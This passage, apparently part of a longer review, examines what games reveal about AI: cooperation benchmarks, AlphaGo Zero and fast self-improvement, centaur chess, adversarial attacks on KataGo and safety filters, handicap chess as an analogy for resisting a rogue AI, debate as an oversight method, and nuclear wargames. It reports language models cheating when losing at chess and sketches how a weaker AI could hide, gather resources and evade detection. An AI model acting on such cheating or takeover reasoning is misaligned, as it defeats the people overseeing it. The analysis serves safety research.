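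The word game Codenames depends heavily on shared language. One player gives a one-word clue, and a teammate guesses which words on the board it refers to. In the contest *MINDGAMES* describes, though, the teammates were also programs, so the results show little about how well language models work with people.

In November 2026, Skillprint (2026), a company that sells game-based AI evaluations, published results that include human partners. Players joined by a virtual rope had to get through eight levels of obstacles and puzzles. The models included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Human teams won 84% of 25 games, while teams of different AI models won 14% of 800.

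The gap is too large to be chance, since 21 wins in 25 games are compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 95%, far above 14%. The main concern is that a model that is bad at timing jumps would lose this game even if it cooperated perfectly. Having one model control all the characters would help separate poor timing from poor cooperation, because a single player has nobody to coordinate with.

The company also ran 128 games with mixed teams of people and AI. These games are the most relevant to working with people, but the company's announcement gives no win rate for them. The company reports that teams of two people and one AI did better when a person led, and that people with AI teammates waited longer, communicated more and fell more often than people in all-human teams. These findings are plausible, but they come from the company's press release about its own product.

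### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Main requirement | Test with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training with an imitator | Recordings of human games | 60 people, Overcooked |
| Fictitious co-play | Dozens of separate training runs | 114 people, Overcooked |
| Other-play | A list of the game's symmetries | 20 people, Hanabi |
| Staying close to human play | A good imitator, and so many human games | 62 people, Diplomacy |
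| Negotiating in language | Human text, and a way to match words to moves | 82 people, Diplomacy |

Studies differ widely in how much human data they use. Carroll and colleagues needed about 16 games per kitchen, while Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained their program on more than 150,000 games. Training with varied AI partners requires no human data, but Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of partners.

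Whether an agent needs human data to cooperate with people probably depends more on how arbitrary their conventions are than on the size of the game. Using both pots in a cooking game is sensible, so an agent can discover it by practising with enough different partners. The meanings of English words are arbitrary, and no amount of self-play would reproduce them. A partner that has to negotiate therefore needs human data, while one that only has to avoid getting in the way may not.

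## Arguments from games to AI safety

Some writers on AI safety infer from games that an AI could improve itself very quickly. Others infer that people will stay useful working alongside AI, or that a weaker side could not successfully resist it. Chess and Go differ from most of life in several ways, and each argument holds only if some of those differences don't matter.

### What chess and Go have that most of life lacks

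| Feature | In chess and Go | A contrasting case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | The legal moves never change | A government can pass a new law in the middle of a dispute |
| An exact simulator | A program can compute the position after any move | Nobody can compute how a patient will respond to a new drug |
| An automatic verdict | The rules determine who won | Scientists can disagree for years about whether an idea was good |
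| Opposed interests | One side's gain is the other's loss | Two nuclear powers in a crisis both want to avoid a war |
| Unlimited retries | A lost training game costs almost nothing | A country can't replay a war |

Many activities share some features with games. A program passes or fails its tests, and the developer can rerun it with little effort, so findings from games carry over to programming more easily than to diplomacy.

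### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of self-improvement

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected progress to come from knowledge and specialised components that many companies build up over time.

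Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted DeepMind's Go program as evidence for his side of the debate over how fast AI could improve. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger than its predecessor, with a simpler design. One laboratory built it without a market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. None of them had redesigned itself, so Yudkowsky concluded that very fast gains don't even require self-improvement.

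Hanson had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *How different AGI software*, where he wrote that large single innovations happen, but most of the value usually comes from many small ones. He replied to the AlphaGo Zero example that computer science already has simple, general tools that are superhuman at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists. One more such tool, he argued, is little evidence about a system that could outdo the whole economy, which would probably need a complicated combination of them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance would change his mind. AlphaGo Zero seems to be one, though only for a board game.

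AlphaGo Zero's fast learning depended on a simulator, automatic scoring and the ability to start a new game immediately. It played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. If each game had been an AI training experiment lasting one day, running them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. The real gap is smaller because researchers run experiments in parallel and learn more from each than AlphaGo Zero learned from a game, but gaining experience in most fields is still slow and expensive. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system but pointed out that people still needed centuries to learn it. He reasonably asked critics to state openly when their arguments assume that the outside world is hard to learn about, and to watch for evidence against that assumption.

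AlphaGo Zero also improved only its policy. People wrote the learning algorithm and chose the network design, and both stayed the same throughout the run. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this bounded self-refinement, because the system improves against a fixed, external standard. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system would also change the standard or its own improvement process. Self-play in board games shows no sign of the accelerating returns that "foom" requires. In Hex, each additional 500 Elo points took about ten times as much training compute as the previous 500.

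Later events partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. DeepMind's lead in Go was short because outsiders built KataGo and other superhuman programs within a few years, which fits Hanson's doubts about one group staying far ahead. Language models fit Yudkowsky's view of architecture better, because one fairly simple design, trained at large scale, now handles writing, programming and mathematics.

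The laboratories' reports are now more relevant to the dispute than Go is. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had a different emphasis in November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported.

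These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the share of work that an AI leads doesn't measure speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, since people have to review what it does. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking. If it continued, the remaining human share would soon no longer limit the speed-up much.

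Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and found that the strongest demonstrated gains came with the most reliable checks, such as formal proof checkers, and the weakest came when a model judged itself. Language-model self-play likewise collapsed when nothing outside the model checked the tasks. In nearly all the papers, people still audit the systems' results, though Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders see only what the leading companies publish. They identify choosing a research direction as the remaining bottleneck. Part of that problem comes before any checking, because someone has to decide what is worth evaluating. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a reasonable guide to the parts of AI research that a computer can score, such as making a training program run faster, but a poor guide to the rest.

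### Whether people stay useful

Kasparov's account of the first freestyle chess tournament became widely known as a hopeful story about work. Tyler Cowen developed the idea in *Average Is Over* (2013), arguing that people who work well with machines will prosper even when the machines are better at the task than they are.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern called this irresponsible. In a comment quoted by avturchin (2018) in *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern argued that engines were obviously going to keep improving until the human partner became a liability. Gwern estimated that human partners were useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. The post's headline puts a ten-year limit on every useful combination of person and machine, a broader claim that isn't in the comment.

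One reader objected that nobody can generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have done so either. That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection. If chess is a bad guide to the future of work, it isn't evidence that people will soon be useless or that they will stay valuable.

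Gwern's dates are also uncertain. The freestyle results of 2014 didn't show whether people still had an advantage, so nobody knows when it ended or how large it was. For Go, Gwern inferred the figure from how strong the programs had become, not from matches between human-AI teams and programs playing alone.

The rules of chess are fixed, so engines spent decades improving at exactly the same task while the person's possible contribution shrank. But most jobs change, and a worker may know things that nobody has told the AI, such as what a client really wants. The rules of chess also determine who wins, so players could see from the results when overruling an engine no longer helped. A company that never finds out whether its decisions were right could keep a person who makes them worse, or remove one who was preventing mistakes.

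*Cyborg Periods* (2023), by Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, presents a more flexible version of the idea. They expect many fields to pass through a human period, a period in which people and AI together do best, and an AI period, but at different times. Chess is an example of this sequence, but the periods may be longer or shorter in other fields. One reply to the essay suggested comparing the person with extra hardware. By that test, a field has in practice entered its AI period if spending the same money on computing power would improve results more, even if the person still helps a little.

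Average results can show that people no longer help a system perform well, but they do not show whether people can protect it from rare failures. Years after professionals had stopped being able to compete with Go programs, an amateur who knew about the ring attack could probably have saved KataGo from many of its losses to the adversary, even though the same amateur would have been no help in ordinary games.

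A person who supervises an AI with wider powers than a chess engine may also have to stop it from doing something effective but unacceptable. Freestyle chess results don't measure how well people can do this, because a chess engine has the same goal as its operator and nobody needs to veto a winning move.

### What the Go attacks imply for language models

KataGo's defeats show that a system can be much better than people and still be unreliable. Language models share the features that made the attacks possible. They are neural networks that learned from a limited range of situations, and an attacker can try many inputs and keep the ones that work. A model's good behaviour over millions of ordinary conversations is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when someone is trying to make it fail.

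The win rates themselves don't carry over to language models, because the adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and got an unambiguous result after every game. A company that offers a language model online can limit the number of attempts, look for suspicious requests and update the model, and an attacker may have to judge each answer without an automatic score. Most of these protections disappear once anyone can download the model.

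Other differences favour the attacker. A Go player can choose from at most 361 points, while a language model accepts almost any text. A single failure may also matter more. One retrained KataGo still lost 3% of its games to an old attack, which is a good result in a match. If a safety filter failed independently in 3% of attempts, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of

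1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

The attacks don't show that people could always find a trick to defeat a dangerous AI. Discovering the ring attack took about a million training games against an opponent that couldn't learn from them or stop playing. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* makes a related point using positions that people understand but Stockfish misjudges. Stockfish still beats everyone because such positions seldom arise unless an opponent can bring them about. An AI could likewise have obvious gaps in its understanding and still win a conflict that didn't depend on them.

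### Winning from a handicap

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, compared humanity's position against a superintelligent AI to that of an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. On this view, the details of the game hardly matter because the amateur can't expect to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal responded with an experiment showing that an amateur can beat a far better player who starts with fewer pieces. People might likewise have far more resources than a rogue AI.

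titotal, who estimated a FIDE rating of about 1100, played Stockfish 14 at full strength. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding gross errors and exchanging pieces. With two bishops removed, the players won two games each. With only a rook removed, titotal lost about 20 games before managing a draw, and needed about 30 more for a win.

LessWrong readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Like an equilibrium player, it plays as if the other side will find the best replies, which is a poor way to recover from a lost position. In an invented example, an engine 8 pawns behind can choose between two moves. Move A keeps the deficit at 8. Move B sets a trap that leaves the engine 9 behind if the opponent sees it and 3 behind if not. Stockfish plays A. But if the opponent overlooks the trap half the time,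 B is much better because it leaves the engine 6 behind on average.

Volunteers have since built versions of Leela Chess Zero that play this way. According to a reply to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they trained its network against Maia, a program that imitates human play. Lichess says the resulting bots avoid exchanges even when that objectively worsens their position, and steer for pawn structures that people rarely see. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the bots, estimated in March 2025 that a person needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even when Leela gave up its queen. titotal's Lichess blitz rating was 1200. The two tests used different time limits, but the gap is very large, and it came from changing how the stronger side played.

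Several matches against strong players followed. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports the match with Aleksandr Lenderman, and *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the results against David Navara and Awonder Liang. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes the games with Hikaru Nakamura. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers a tournament, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) covers a prize challenge.

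| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Opponent's time, before extra seconds per move | Leela's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 3–7 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes | 15–3 |
| Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| Nine titled players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes | 11.5–5.5 |
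| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating. Between their matches, Leela switched from an ordinary network to one trained for handicap games, and its score rose from 30% to 68%. That is a gain of about 280 Elo points, though the matches, at ten and fourteen games, were too short to measure it precisely.

The humans' thinking time mattered as much as the material handicap. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against leading grandmasters, but 2321 across the whole Jerusalem event, where players had 90 minutes. Leela moved quickly in both. Kaufman estimates that at slow speeds a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even against Leela without a knight. The strong amateurs and masters in Jerusalem still had to play very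 well to win with an extra rook, and none of them won a game with a Lichess accuracy below 97%.

Statistics from ordinary online games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing or choose a smaller advantage once they start winning, and that they play worse because they copy Leela's fast pace. The matches in the table partly avoid the first problem, but not always the second.

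Miles's comparison is too strong, since a large enough advantage does defeat a superior player, as Xiong showed and as any strong grandmaster could show in a slower game. But the advantage has to be much larger than titotal's experiment suggested. A margin that is enough against one opponent may not be enough against another that is no better at normal chess but has learned how people go wrong. Programs that can overcome large handicaps can also have serious weaknesses. One participant in the LessWrong discussion reported that KataGo can give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game, yet Kellin Pelrine beat a KataGo-based program after giving it nine.

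### When a player can refuse the game

A person playing Leela has to take turns on the same board until the game ends. Outside chess, the side with more resources can decline to play or change the rules. For example, people could refuse to connect an AI to important systems, or switch off its computers. titotal observes that it would be hard for an AI to use its intelligence to stop a missile heading for its server farm.

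In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that Nazi Germany could have wrecked Britain's economy with a bolder version of Operation Bernhard, its forgery of British banknotes during the Second World War. Another replied that the British government could have issued a new, more secure note and used tax and bank records to restore people's savings. Unlike a chess player who has fallen into a trap, a society can change many of its rules when an attacker exploits them.

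But the more intelligent side could also act outside the rules. Even in chess, language models have sometimes cheated when they were losing. Several participants pointed out that an intelligent side with few resources would hide, make allies, and gather resources until it was ready for an open fight. titotal's scenario depends on people detecting a rogue AI early, but intelligence would help the AI avoid detection. Chess also gives the slower side time to think, because the faster side must wait its turn. In a conflict without turns, a much faster AI could act many times before people responded.

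How large an advantage the weaker side needs also depends on its aim. Players in the 2026 challenge could draw fairly easily, because Leela usually allowed a repetition of moves while it was still far behind. They had a reason to play on only because the prize required a winning score. If people only need to prevent an AI from taking control, not defeat it, the comparable result is a draw, and a smaller advantage might be enough. However, Leela allows repetitions because of a setting its developers chose, and another system need not accept a draw.

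### Debate as a game

Some researchers want to use games to make AI safer. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a game for questions that are too hard for a human supervisor to answer. Two copies of a model give answers and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave more true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. The game is zero-sum, so a developer can train the model by self-play.

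A simple example shows why a debate could help a judge who can't check the whole answer. One debater claims to know the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the other says the total is wrong. The first must then state the sum of each half. If the total is wrong, either the two sums don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong too. The second debater picks a half with a wrong sum, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge can look it up.

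Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to make the argument precise. A judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question that has a short, easily checked proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle what researchers believe is a much larger class of questions, including which player wins from a given Hex position on a board of any size. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels, one of them arguing for a wrong digit.

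Like chess, debate has two players with opposed interests and can be repeated with little effort. But the rules of chess determine who won, however well the players play, whereas a person decides who won a debate. The method works only if that person tends to favor the true answer. Irving and colleagues explicitly assume that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Suppose instead that a certain false answer wins 55% of the time against an honest opponent. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, lying earns 0.1 per debate on average. Self-play will then reinforce the lie, and longer training will make the model better at telling it.

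The example with 1,024 numbers is an easy case because the error always lies in one half or the other. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described long arguments whose flaw neither debater could locate, even though both knew that the conclusion was wrong. The honest debater then has no specific error to show the judge.

Later evidence is encouraging for questions whose answers can be found in a text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the models could read but the human judges could not. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine, so the judges had a partial check on the facts. It is less clear how well judges would do on questions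 of research strategy or ethics, where no text contains the answer.

### Simulated nuclear crises as tests of behaviour

Researchers can also use games to test how a model behaves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

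On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, so the models could bluff. They acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident rule replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

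In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concession options. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold."

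Full nuclear war was rarer, and the accident rule caused most of it. The rule twice escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to full nuclear war, while Gemini chose it deliberately once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises Payne for including the accidents in the totals for the models' behaviour. The criticism is justified, because although Payne's main text explains what happened, the table gives GPT-5.2 the highest rate of full nuclear war, and some footnotes describe the accidental outcomes as its choices. GPT-5.2 was still hardly restrained, since it had chosen a nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other.

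Payne puts more weight on the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Its typical peak escalation also rose sharply with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* concludes that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough, and the results support that modest conclusion.

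It is harder to say what these results predict about how models would behave elsewhere. The simulated crisis was more like chess than a real one would be, because every game had a winner, even if it ended with a nuclear strike at the deadline. A model facing certain defeat therefore had little to lose by escalating, whereas real leaders share an interest in avoiding nuclear war even when they are losing. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, so Gemini may have been playing its assigned part when it wrote that its unpredictable reputation was a tool.

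According to stzifkas (2026), in *The Models Learned Escalation From Us*, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie raise a different objection. Military planners run wargames to see how people reason under pressure, not to find the best move, and a model's behaviour doesn't show this. This is a strong objection to using models in place of human players, but a weaker one if the aim is to learn about the models. A comparison with people would help with that aim, but Payne's games had no human players. Payne does cite a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

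Some evidence suggests that a model's style persists from one game to another. Payne sees parallels with an earlier prisoner's dilemma tournament, in which Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's were cooperative and Claude was flexible. But that tournament used older models, and GPT-5.2's sudden change under a deadline shows how unstable a model's style can be even within one simulation.

In one respect, a simulation may be better evidence about a language model than about a person. A person knows that a wargame isn't real, but a model advising a government would also receive a real crisis as text, perhaps in much the same form as Payne's scenarios. If the real instructions resembled the simulated ones, we could reasonably expect similar advice. Payne's results show that these models can recommend nuclear escalation under certain instructions, which is a good reason to test any model proposed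 for such a role. We can't use the results to estimate how likely a model would be to do so in a real crisis, because that depends on the instructions, the information and the people who would read its advice.
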